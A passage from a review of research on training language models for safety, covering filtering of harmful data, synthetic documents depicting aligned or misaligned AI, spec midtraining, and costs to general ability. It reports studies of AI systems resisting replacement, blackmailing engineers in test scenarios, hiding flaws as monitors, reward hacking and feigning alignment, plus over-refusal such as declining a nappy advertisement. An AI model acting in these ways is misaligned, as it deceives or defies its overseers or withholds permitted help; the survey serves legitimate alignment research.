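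SafeLM's safety measures also make it less helpful on some harmless requests, which its own evaluation did not detect. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects. But when Li, Tang and colleagues asked SafeLM to write an advertisement for nappies, it declined, partly because the product was for children. On 300 ordinary requests, SafeLM scored 88.7% for helpfulness, compared with 93.7% for the baseline and 96.0% for the model with verdicts. SafeLM's post-training could be responsible for some of these refusals.

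Attack success rates can be compared within each of the two projects but not between them. On the same set of unfinished harmful prompts, the ordinary base model in *Safety Pretraining* had a rate of 44%, and the one in *Beyond Safe Data* had 9.9%. The models were the same size but were trained on different text, and the teams used different judges in at least some of their tests.

### How much bad text to keep

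SafeLM's results suggested that deleting all harmful text can make a model less safe. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this may be because a model needs enough examples of bad text to form a distinct internal representation of it, which later training can suppress.

A model represents many concepts as directions in its internal state, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. The team measures the entanglement of concept i as

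E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all other concepts j

where v_i and v_j are directions of length 1. If the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for medical language, then moving the model one unit away from toxicity also shifts its medical language by 0.8. At an overlap of 0.1, the side effect is much smaller. In a very small model trained on artificial sequences, a rare concept became less entangled as the team added more examples of it.

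They then trained 1-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text, to which they added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language. These posts made up between 0% and 25% of each model's training data. The table compares the models trained with 0% and 10% 4chan posts on two tests of toxic output, where lower scores are better. Steering means shifting the model's internal state away from the toxic direction while it writes.

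| Correction | ToxiGen, 0% | ToxiGen, 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |

The model trained on some 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained without it before correction, but less toxic after every kind of correction. The benefit was small with supervised fine-tuning and large with DPO and steering. The benefit of steering began to shrink when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data. The best share could be quite different for a larger model trained on more varied text.

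The team also tried two ways of labelling text with its toxicity during pretraining, much as Korbak and colleagues had. These labels lowered the ToxiGen score to 22.0 or 19.0, but the RealToxicityPrompts score only to 28.3 or 30.1. Weakly steering a model trained on 10% toxic text lowered both scores further and harmed its predictions of ordinary text less.

The evidence that toxic text also protects against attacks is weaker. With strong steering, attacks succeeded on 46% of 200 harmful requests for the model trained without 4chan text and 38.5% for the model trained with it. This difference of 15 requests could easily be due to chance. Without steering, the rates were 80% and 82%.

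Maini and colleagues found that exposure to bad text can make later safety training work better, as did Li, Chen and colleagues. One team left the text as it was, and the other rewrote most of it. Tice and colleagues, who tried deleting discussions of AI, likewise think early alignment does not obviously require filtering all the training data.

That conclusion probably does not extend to dangerous knowledge. Toxicity is mainly a way of speaking, so a model that knows insults does little harm if it doesn't use them. Instructions for making a weapon remain dangerous even when safety training suppresses them, because someone who can fine-tune the model may recover them. Among the methods tested in MedSafetyWorld, only deleting the harmful facts brought successful attacks close to zero both in use and after fine-tuning. Developers may therefore need to keep toxic text but delete dangerous instructions,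 even if this leaves the model less able to answer some legitimate questions.

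## Documents about how an AI should act, and whether their effect lasts

Refusals and safety verdicts prepare a model for harmful requests but give it little guidance when nobody has asked for anything harmful, for example when an AI agent reads in a company's email that a newer system will replace it. The web has plenty of text about AI systems in such situations, and in much of it the AI turns against people. Several teams have therefore trained models on documents that show AI systems behaving well or explain why they should. These documents usually change how a model describes its values and answers questions about hypothetical dilemmas, but the evidence that they change its behavior after full post-training is mixed.

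### How a description can become behaviour

If a text begins "You are an AI assistant", a base model's continuation depends on what the model has read about AI, even if it hasn't read about the exact situation. Through out-of-context learning, a model can learn a general statement from one set of documents and apply it in a setting where nothing repeats the statement. For example, a model that has read many stories about AI monitors hiding security flaws may hide one itself when a prompt casts it as a monitor. Dangerous behavior that a model learns in this way from text about dangerous AI is called self-fulfilling misalignment.

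Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model shows when told to act as an AI. One simplified way to write it is

P(misaligned) = Σ_c P(c | AI) · P(misaligned | c)

where c is a kind of character that the model has learned to associate with AI. Suppose there are only two, a loyal assistant that chooses a misaligned action 5% of the time and a schemer that does so 85% of the time. If the model gives them equal weight, it chooses the misaligned action in 45% of cases. If documents about loyal assistants raise that character's weight to 95%, the rate falls to 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 85% = 9%. The model still knows how a schemer would act, so a prompt or a later round of training could bring the schemer back.

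Post-training also changes the weights, since each example of a good answer makes the model more likely to act as the loyal assistant. The documents are worth adding only if they have an effect that post-training alone would not produce.

### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues measured the alignment prior with 4,174 questions. Each question describes a situation an AI is in and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned and would help the AI avoid shutdown, gain resources or protect its goals. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals, or make it appear to follow them while being loyal to the AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety and 1,503 from a textbook. Small models often favour whichever answer comes first, so the team asked every question in eight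 formats that varied the wording and the order of the answers.

For each article-based question, other models wrote thousands of documents about an AI in a similar situation, in the form of research papers, news stories, lecture transcripts and film summaries. In the aligned set, the AI takes the aligned action, with an explanation of why it avoided the alternative. In the misaligned set, it makes the opposite choice. The team generated no documents for the textbook questions, so these questions test whether the effect extends to situations without matching documents.

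The ordinary base model chose the misaligned action on 45% of the article-based questions. Deleting text about AI from the training data lowered the rate to 31%, and adding aligned documents, at about 1% of the data, lowered it to 9%. Adding the same amount of misaligned documents raised it only to 51%. On the textbook questions, the rates were 40% for the ordinary model, 22% for the model trained without text about AI, 6% for the one with aligned documents and 40% for the one with misaligned documents.

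Good examples therefore helped much more than the removal of bad ones. However, the textbook questions resemble the documents in subject and style, so they are a mild test of generalization. In a side experiment that provided a harder test, the team used fiction, including out-of-copyright novels rewritten to give the hero a loyal AI companion. These stories reduced misaligned choices much less than the aligned documents did. This may be because much of fiction is plot and scenery, but fiction is also less like the test.

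### What remained after post-training

The team then gave every model the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the article-based questions. For the last column, the team added a system prompt (an instruction that comes before the conversation) describing the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Change to the training text | Base model | After post-training | With system prompt |
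|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Text about AI deleted | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Aligned documents in a final billion tokens | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
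| Misaligned documents in a final billion tokens | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

With the system prompt, the model that had read aligned documents throughout chose the misaligned action on 9% of questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The gap was 36 points before post-training and 24 points after, so about two-thirds of the effect remained. The advantage from deleting text about AI shrank by more than half.

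Adding aligned documents late in training worked almost as well. With the system prompt, including 500 million tokens of these documents in the final billion tokens of training gave the same result as spreading 5.5 billion tokens of them over pretraining and midtraining. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing base model without repeating pretraining.

Without the system prompt, post-training made all three models trained on aligned documents worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that the safety examples in the post-training data, which mostly concern toxic content and dangerous requests, do little to discourage deception or the pursuit of power. Post-training seems to have moved all the models towards a middling rate, from above or below.

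The exception is the model trained on misaligned documents throughout, which ended with a much lower rate of misaligned choices than the ordinary model. The team suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target, as in the experiments with 4chan text. But the two models trained on misaligned documents late also had plenty of exposure, and they ended with much higher rates than the ordinary model. Those two share the ordinary model's pretraining run, whereas the exception came from a separate run. Its rate of misaligned choices also fell sharply early in midtraining, even though the share of misaligned documents had not changed, and the team cannot explain why. With only one run of each kind, this result is a poor reason to add misaligned documents on purpose.

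The comparison with other open models raises more doubt about the method. OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B had no added documents of this kind, but far more ordinary training than the team's models. With the same system prompt, they chose the misaligned action on 7.7% and 13.3% of the questions, respectively. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, chose it on less than 1%. On obvious dilemmas such as these, better general training can apparently have the same effect as the aligned documents had on a weaker model.

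Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned their finished models further. After 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, the models were about as aligned as they had been after post-training, with no sign of the rebound expected under elasticity. But when the team trained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, every model became broadly misaligned, regardless of its pretraining data.

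*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar failure in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers generated about 200 million tokens of documents that presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find flaws in their training tasks. They hoped that a model that saw such cheating as acceptable would not become broadly misaligned after learning to cheat, but it did.

### Documents that explain the reasons

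Examples of good behaviour don't show why the assistant behaves that way. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) use documents to supply the reason in *Model Spec Midtraining*, a project from the Anthropic Fellows Program. They start with a model spec, a developer's written account of how its model should act. They train a model on many synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it, then fine-tune it on conversations in which an assistant follows the spec.

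In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 8B models on identical statements about cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. They had first trained one model on documents that explained these tastes as a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them as a liking for American culture. After fine-tuning, the first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese examples generalized less well, so the documents worked mainly by changing what the model learned from the examples.

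In a more serious test, the model acts as a company's email agent. The model discovers that the company may replace it, and it could prevent this by leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, recall that models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios of this kind.

The spec for this test explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that good ends justify harmful means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were single questions and answers, with no tools, no emails and no threat to discover. The table shows how often the models took a harmful action.

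| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the following | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then the same fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The documents accounted for most of the improvement in Qwen2.5, but in Qwen3, fine-tuning alone produced 40 of the 47 points of improvement. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) later measured the released models again in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* and found that the documents contributed even less in Qwen3, lowering the figure from 14.0% with fine-tuning alone to 10.7% when the documents were added. In Qwen2.5, the figure fell from 47.9% to 3.3%, close to the original results.

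Li and colleagues also varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000, always after training on 41 million tokens of spec documents. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to achieve the same result. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the examples had no written reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did. These ratios count only the fine-tuning examples, and a developer would still have to generate the documents.

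When Qwen3 was trained on many examples with written reasoning, the documents no longer gave an advantage, because the model almost never misbehaved with or without them. The documents may add nothing at that scale, or the test may have become too easy to reveal a difference. Developers of frontier models do a great deal of reasoning training, so whether the method would help them depends on which explanation is right.

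The team used the same method to compare three ways of writing a spec with the same five rules. One version gave only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third, similar in length to the second, split them into many detailed subrules. Both longer versions reduced harmful actions and made the models less likely to misuse a safety policy to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, such reasoning appeared in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

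The agent tests provide limited evidence about early training for two reasons. The spec dealt directly with self-preservation, which the tests also measure, so only the format was unfamiliar. The team also started these runs from already instruction-tuned models, to see whether the method could improve models in use. The cheese experiment started from a base model, but it tested nothing related to safety.

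### A larger model with reasoning training

OpenAI tested Tice and colleagues' aligned and misaligned documents on a model similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model the company released in 2025. After standard pretraining, the researchers trained one version of the model on 230,000 aligned documents (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of misaligned documents. A third version, the baseline, skipped this step.

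All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not hide or amplify the effect of the documents. Every version reasoned before answering the tests.

On the two-option questions, the version trained on aligned documents chose the aligned action most often and the version trained on misaligned documents least often, as expected. But the differences were smaller than in the 6.9-billion-parameter models, and all three versions chose the aligned action much more often than those models did. The differences were smaller still on the textbook questions.

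The chat tests covered compliance with OpenAI's model spec, deception in conversations taken from ChatGPT, blackmail, sabotage of human oversight and other problems. On five of the seven tests, the versions trained on aligned documents scored about the same as those trained on misaligned ones. The aligned documents gave the better result on blackmail, and the misaligned ones did so on a benchmark of difficult trade-offs that affect human well-being.

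Both versions did at least as well as the baseline on every chat test. This suggests that the subject of the documents mattered more than the behaviour they describe. OpenAI hypothesizes that training on any documents about alignment failures makes a model more sensitive to them, which would help reinforcement learning improve its behaviour. The documents might also have helped the models recognize when they were being tested, but the researchers did not check for this.

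The agent tests measured scheming, as well as cheating on programming tasks that have no honest solution. The version trained on the aligned documents scored best on some tests and worst on another, and the averages of the three versions did not differ significantly. Reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents. As it went on, scores improved on every chat test except blackmail, even though none of it was safety training.

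### Gemini 3 Flash learns to state its values first

Google DeepMind tried a version of spec midtraining on a production model, Gemini 3 Flash, in *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits*, an informal research update from June 2026. The team wrote a short list of desirable traits for the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro then generated forum threads, blog posts, emails and research papers set in a world where Gemini has those traits. It also generated conversations that show the traits, which the team used for supervised fine-tuning after training on the documents.

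Most of the tests differed from this training in more than one way. In one, the model plays a therapist and another model plays a client who tries to make the therapist endorse increasingly severe delusions. In another, an auditing model has five turns to get the model to violate a chosen trait. In the other two, the model acts as an agent and is either pressured to break rules to meet a target or threatened with replacement. Fine-tuning on the conversations improved results on all four tests. Midtraining improved them on most, and the benefits of the two often added up.

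The documents taught the model to state its values before they changed how it acted. When the team asked open questions, such as what three important values are, the midtrained models named the chosen traits much more often than models that were only fine-tuned. But early versions that could name the traits did not reliably show them in conversation. A developer who checks midtraining by asking a model about its values could therefore conclude too soon that it has worked.

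The team also went many weeks without a positive result. Starting from a post-trained model was especially hard, because training on the documents made it lose the ability to use tools. This failure could be mistaken for a refusal to do something harmful. Starting from a pretrained checkpoint seemed to help.

Repetition in the synthetic data was another problem. In one early dataset, the assistant asked for clarification whenever a request was vague. Each conversation looked reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Documents can have the same fault if every one shows the chosen trait. The team found it useful to plan which trait a document would show, how it would show it and why, and then have a model criticize and rewrite each draft. The team did not test the value of each step separately.

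### When later examples point the other way

Baines and colleagues studied when such documents fail. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading crews to voyages. One set of documents describes clerks who follow a charter, which has fixed rules for sharing out the work and never mentions price. Another set describes clerks who always try to make the most money. They trained models of 12 to 110 billion parameters on one set or the other, gave them basic instruction tuning and then fine-tuned them to choose crews.

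In the first version of this fine-tuning, the charter and the profit motive always led to the same choice, just as the cheese examples fitted two different values. The team then tested the largest model on cases where the two conflicted. It followed the charter 90% of the time when its documents had described the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time when they had described the profit motive.

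The team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples (2%) with examples that supported the opposite motive. These few dozen pages had more effect than the 190 million tokens of documents. The charter model now followed the charter in only 13% of cases, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew in 46%.

The result is less strange than that ratio makes it look, because a model that follows the charter already gets the other 8,028 examples right, and training on them neither weakens nor strengthens its tendency to follow the charter. Only the 164 contrary examples cause a large loss, and they all push the model in the same direction. The practical danger remains, because a developer could easily overlook such a small share of conflicting examples in a real post-training set, particularly if graders sometimes reward the wrong behavior.

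The two charter models were almost indistinguishable in ordinary conversation. Both could describe the rules, and their answers favoured following them over making a profit, but one model usually put profit first in its actions. This is a clearer example of the gap between stated values and behaviour that Google DeepMind observed.

Another experiment tested whether documents can teach rules that the later examples leave out. The team fine-tuned models on examples that demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. Training on documents about the charter raised compliance with the other two clauses from 19% to 53% in the 110-billion-parameter model, but only from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gains shrank in both models when the documents described these clauses without showing a clerk apply them. This is an important weakness, because part of the appeal of such documents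 is that they might cover situations nobody can demonstrate.

The result was worse for a second invented subject, a programming language called Python 4. Fine-tuning models on four of its unusual rules made them less likely to use four others that they had only read about. Most of these experiments used one run per condition, but the pattern appeared at every model size.

### Why the results differ

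| Study | Documents | Model | Later training | Tests | Effect of the documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Stories and reports of AI behaving well, 0.5–5.5 billion tokens | 6.9B | SFT and DPO, with general safety examples | Two-option questions | Large, and most of it survives |
| Li and colleagues | Discussion of a spec, 41 million tokens in the agent tests | 8B and 32B | SFT on examples that follow the spec | Preferences, email agent | Large in one 32B model, small in the other |
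| OpenAI | The same kind as Tice and colleagues, 340 million tokens | Similar to o4-mini | Reasoning training, no safety examples | Questions, chat, agents | Small on questions, inconsistent elsewhere |
| Google DeepMind | Accounts of Gemini's traits | Gemini 3 Flash | SFT on examples of the traits | Conversations, agents | Better results on most tests |
| Baines and colleagues | Accounts of a charter or profit motive, up to 1 billion tokens | 12B–110B | SFT or reinforcement learning | Choices in an invented world | Large unless later examples conflict |

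Differences in evaluation format explain much of the apparent conflict between Tice and colleagues' results and OpenAI's. Both found an effect on two-option questions, but only OpenAI also ran realistic chat and agent tests, where the effect was inconsistent. Tice and colleagues' smaller models could not have performed the agent tasks, so it is unknown whether the documents would have helped on those tasks.

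The type of document may explain why spec midtraining did better on agent tests. Its documents discuss principles and reasons, while the documents in OpenAI's test describe one choice after another in fictional situations. The amount of text probably doesn't explain the difference, since OpenAI used about eight times as many tokens as Li and colleagues. But no team has compared the two kinds of document with everything else held fixed.

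Model size doesn't explain the difference well. In the invented world, the documents strongly affected the 110-billion-parameter model but had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter model at any dose. However, a more capable model already behaves better on simple questions, so documents have less room to improve it. That could explain OpenAI's smaller gaps on the questions, but not the results of the agent tests, where models still misbehaved.

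Later training seems the most important difference. The teams that reported gains on conversations and agent tasks trained their models on documents and then on examples of the same values in practice. OpenAI gave its model no such examples. If documents work mainly by shaping what a model learns from examples, as the cheese experiment suggests, they would have had little effect in OpenAI's test.

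Reinforcement learning may also weaken the effect directly. Baines and colleagues used the same ambiguous task to train a 26-billion-parameter model in two ways. Reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points with supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning. When the model could reason first, reinforcement learning reduced the benefit only slightly, but the model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then picked the cheapest crew.

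*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that models trained to prefer certain cheeses and to hold pro-American views kept the cheese preference more reliably. After reinforcement learning on harmless prompts, the models still expressed the cheese preference 90.0–99.7% of the time, but the range for the pro-American preference was 18.8–89.0%. Narrow tastes may be easier to preserve than broad values. Ordinary reinforcement learning on code did not increase harmful actions in an agent test.

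The effect of training on these documents can disappear after a little unrelated fine-tuning, but it can also last. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), models trained on roughly 3,000 documents about compassion for animals scored 77% on a test of that value, compared with 40% for instruction tuning. This advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction-tuning examples. Kutasov and colleagues, however, found that training on documents about Claude's constitution improved behaviour on unfamiliar agent tests, and that such effects could persist through later reinforcement learning.

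One experiment could resolve much of the disagreement. A developer would train a frontier base model on spec documents, add examples that follow the spec, run full reasoning training and then test the model with the agent tests. Comparing it with versions trained without the documents, without the examples and without either would show what each contributes.

### Could the documents backfire?

Even if the documents work on current models, a more capable model might notice that they are fabricated. The speculative essay *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that such a model could come to distrust its developers. Language models are good at recognizing who or what wrote a text, and nothing else in the training data refers to the events in these documents. The model could conclude that its developers had tried to mislead it about the world.

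The model could then imitate a familiar character, the child who discovers that its parents have lied and rebels against them. If it did, it might deceive its developers while appearing aligned. The essay's author prefers honest training text, such as a constitution that sets out ethical principles without inventing facts.

One commenter replied that there is no evidence for this outcome. A model that starts with good values seems less likely to resent its training than a neutral model that developers correct afterwards. Developers could also tell the model that the stories are synthetic and explain their purpose. The commenter cited 2025 research by Slocum and colleagues in which models absorbed a document's contents about as well when its source was described as unreliable as when it was described as reliable.

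The author answered that the same research found implanted beliefs to be brittle when they contradict basic knowledge about the world. More capable models have more detailed knowledge, so more of the synthetic documents might contradict it. Slocum and colleagues had also used about 20 million tokens, while Tice and colleagues generated 11 billion. If pretraining can instil lasting good character, it could also instil lasting distrust.

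Another commenter argued that a base model can hardly feel deceived during pretraining, because it has no settled identity then. To feel deceived later, it would have to remember the documents in detail and single them out from all the other synthetic text that developers use to teach mathematics or code. The author replied that invented news reports about AI misrepresent the world, unlike textbook exercises.

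No experiment supports the objection so far, but it applies more to a news report about an AI that never existed than to a discussion of a spec the developer really uses, which can be entirely true. Labelling the documents would take little work, but it would reverse some current practice. Baines and colleagues, for example, told the models that wrote their documents to make them pass for human writing and never to mention training.

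*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that avoids most of the fabrication. The method keeps real documents and adds first-person reflections, based on a written constitution, to about 10% of them. Post-training then associates the voice in those reflections with the assistant. Because the reflections are opinions about real texts, they contain no events that the model could later discover were invented.

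## What narrow objectives cost in general ability

All of these methods train models partly on material much narrower than ordinary text, such as lists of facts, proofs or stories about AI. Researchers call any resulting loss of general ability an alignment tax. Some methods avoid this loss. For example, Tan and colleagues' model did better on standard benchmarks after training with a judge. Other methods have lowered reasoning scores or left models unable to use tools, and some narrow training has changed how models behave on unrelated subjects.

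### How a model loses abilities

A model stores all its abilities in the same weights, so learning new material can damage old skills. When a training step reduces the loss on new text, the loss on old text changes by about

ΔL_old ≈ −η ∇L_old · ∇L_new

where η is the learning rate and each ∇L, a gradient, lists how fast that loss rises as each weight grows. If the gradients point in similar directions, the old loss falls too. If they conflict, the old loss rises, and nothing in the new text corrects it. Adding ordinary text to the same step contributes a further term, −η‖∇L_old‖², which pushes the old loss back down. The interference between Bergadena and Milan in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments was damage of this kind.

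Training can also narrow the range of answers a model is likely to give. After Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with DPO alone, the right answer appeared among its 50 most likely answers for fewer questions. When it did appear, its average probability rose from 12% to 34%. Training had concentrated probability on fewer answers, so sampling several times would turn up fewer different ones.

Narrow material may also displace useful text. For example, deleting every harmful outcome from MedSafetyWorld lowered accuracy on acceptable questions. But a small change in the mix does little harm. Tice and colleagues replaced 9.3% of one model's pretraining text with repeats of other documents, and the model's average score on seven benchmarks fell by about a point.

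Finally, a model can learn a behavior without learning when to use it. Google DeepMind's model asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?" after fine-tuning on conversations in which the assistant asked questions when requests were vague. "Ask if the request is vague" and "always ask" fit such examples equally well, so minimizing the loss does not favor the first rule.

Suppose 10% of the examples are instead clear requests with direct answers. A model that asks 90% of the time, whatever the request, now has an average loss of −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.33 on the choice between asking and answering. A model that checks whether the request is vague can reduce this loss to zero.

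Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, attribute similar faults in released models to the way developers assemble post-training data from separate sets, each meant to teach one behaviour. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. GPT-5.1 turned a list of plans for different kinds of weather into Python code, apparently because the list kept using the word "if". The team used an automated search for such failures, so the examples don't show how common they are. Most of the prompts still caused failures after rewording, though, so these were not one-off results.

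### PretrainRL on general benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on five general benchmarks before and after PretrainRL, and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same facts.

| Benchmark | Before | After PretrainRL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 52.39 | 52.01 | 31.76 |
| C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese) | 50.81 | 49.06 | 29.38 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.62 | 80.97 | 0.53 |
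| MATH (competition mathematics) | 14.46 | 17.22 | 0.26 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 71.80 | 66.07 | 4.02 |

The PretrainRL paper concludes that its method causes no noticeable decline in general ability. That is fair for MMLU but not for BBH, where the share of wrong answers rose from 28.2% to 33.9%. BBH has about 6,500 questions, so an increase of 5.7 points is too large to be explained by the choice of questions. On GSM8K, the model got about 35 fewer of the 1,319 questions right, which could be chance.

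The average over all five benchmarks fell by only 1.6 points, partly because MATH rose by 2.8, but that gain does not make up for worse reasoning elsewhere. It is also hard to explain, since PretrainRL trains on no mathematics. The starting MATH score is oddly low for a model that solves 84% of GSM8K, so the test may partly measure how the model formats its answers.

A longer run might reduce general ability more. The team also trained on EntityQuestions, another set of factual questions, using 8.7 million training pairs, but reported only factual accuracy for those models.

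The SFT results look like they came from a broken training run. A score of 0.53% on GSM8K means seven correct answers, and many BBH tasks offer so few options that random guessing would score far above 4%. The model had probably stopped answering in a form that the tests could score, perhaps because it had learned to reply to everything with a short name. The results show that narrow training can make a model useless for other work, but not that SFT must do so or that moving the same facts into continued pretraining prevents it. PretrainRL's next-token term trains on much the same questions and answers, so the training settings may matter more than whether the stage is called SFT or continued pretraining.

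### Repeating a fact too often

Several of the PretrainRL researchers earlier studied how often a pretraining corpus should repeat a fact. In *How to inject knowledge efficiently?*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025) took 28,108 facts from Wikidata and removed every paragraph containing any of them from a corpus of educational web pages. They put each fact back as a short sentence, between 10 and 10,000 times, and trained models of 137 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch on 58 billion tokens. To test recall, they checked whether each model gave the right answer a higher probability than three wrong ones.

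Recall rose with repetition, peaked and then collapsed, eventually falling below that of a model that had never seen the facts. Near the peak, the results fit

P(F) = a · F^b · exp(−cF)

where F is the number of repetitions, P is the share of facts recalled, and a, b and c are constants for each model. The derivative is zero when b = cF, so recall peaks at F = b/c. For example, if b = 0.2 and c = 0.0004, the peak comes at 500 repetitions. At 5,000, the first factor is 1.58 times its value at the peak, but the exponential has shrunk to 0.17 of its value there, so recall is about a quarter of its maximum. The formula can't hold far from the peak, because random guessing among four answers already scores 25%.

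Larger models recalled more at any given frequency but peaked earlier. Lv and colleagues predict the best frequency for a larger model with

F(C) = A / C^α + E

where A, α and E are constants and C is the training compute, about six operations per parameter per token. This works only for a fixed amount of text. More text also raises C, so the formula would predict an earlier peak, but in runs with 75 and 100 billion tokens the peak came later.

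Overfitting to a few fixed sentences is a more plausible cause of the collapse than displacement of other text. At ten tokens a sentence, 1,000 repetitions of every fact take up 0.28 billion tokens, or 0.5% of the corpus, and even 10,000 take up only 5%, which is too little for displacement to explain the collapse. Using ten or a hundred wordings made little difference in the larger models, but the team tested this only at 100 repetitions, where overfitting may not yet have been a problem.

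Although the paper concludes that too much repetition harms generalization, it measures only recall of the inserted facts. It shows that training for recall can end up reducing recall, but not how much mathematical or reasoning ability the model loses. PretrainRL shows the model each right answer about 15 times on PopQA, so its losses on BBH probably have a cause other than too much repetition.

### What alignment documents cost

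Tice and colleagues tested their finished models on seven benchmarks. The table shows the four whose scores changed most and the average of all seven, in percent.

| Documents about aligned AI | MMLU | ARC-Easy | GSM8K | PIQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 85 | 35 | 66 | 49 |
| Throughout | 51 | 74 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| Midtraining only | 47 | 83 | 37 | 58 | 47 |
| Final billion tokens | 47 | 83 | 36 | 63 | 47 |

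They describe this as an average loss of at most 4 points and a minimal tax, but some scores fell much further. The model that read the documents throughout lost 11 points each on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Each PIQA question has two options, so a score of 55% is barely better than guessing. The two models that read the documents late lost 6 points on MMLU.

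Some of these losses may be noise. Each version had only one run, and the model with documents throughout came from a separate pretraining run with its data in a different order. Tice and colleagues also point out that the developers of the web text they used had tuned it for several of these benchmarks, so almost any addition might lower the scores. The losses in the other two models are harder to dismiss, because those models share their pretraining run with the ordinary one. Training on 5 billion tokens of unrelated synthetic text would have shown whether the documents' subject mattered.

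Google DeepMind had more trouble with a larger model, Gemini 3 Flash. Early attempts at midtraining often severely reduced its abilities, but the final versions showed no significant decline in side-by-side comparisons of chat answers or on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software. Published results usually come from the version that worked, so they understate the risk for a developer trying the method for the first time.

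### Forgetting in real pipelines

Laboratory studies of continual learning, in which a model learns one task after another, often report catastrophic forgetting. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found far less forgetting when they compared nearly 30 pairs of real models, each pair consisting of one model from before a stage of training and one from after.

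They count the questions that a model answered correctly before the stage and incorrectly afterwards. An average can conceal these losses. Suppose accuracy is 60% both before and after, but the model has lost 15% of the questions and gained another 15%. On a test with k options, lucky guesses alone should produce a loss of

F_chance = (1 − a_pre)(1 − a_post) / (k − 1)

where a_pre and a_post are the accuracies before and after. With four options, this is 0.4 × 0.4 / 3 = 5.3%, so about 9.7% of the questions are real losses, even though the score has not moved. PretrainRL's drop of 0.4 points on MMLU could hide a larger loss in the same way.

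Harmon and colleagues found that instruction tuning and reasoning training from a base model mostly caused low (below 10%) to moderate (10–20%) forgetting. Losses were higher on questions about culture and general knowledge, while performance in mathematics improved. Continued pretraining on code or mathematics also caused low to moderate forgetting, but brought little improvement outside the subject trained on.

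Models with large amounts of reasoning training in several subjects forgot less than models trained heavily on code alone, so the breadth of the data seemed to matter. Part of the difference was in format, because some code models put their answers inside programs, where the test did not detect them. Developers can fix a lost format more easily than a lost fact, but both harm users.

These results are reassuring about the usual pipelines, which draw on broad data and years of tuning. Early alignment is more of a concern because a list of facts or a set of stories about AI resembles the narrow data that caused the most forgetting.

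### When narrow training changes conduct

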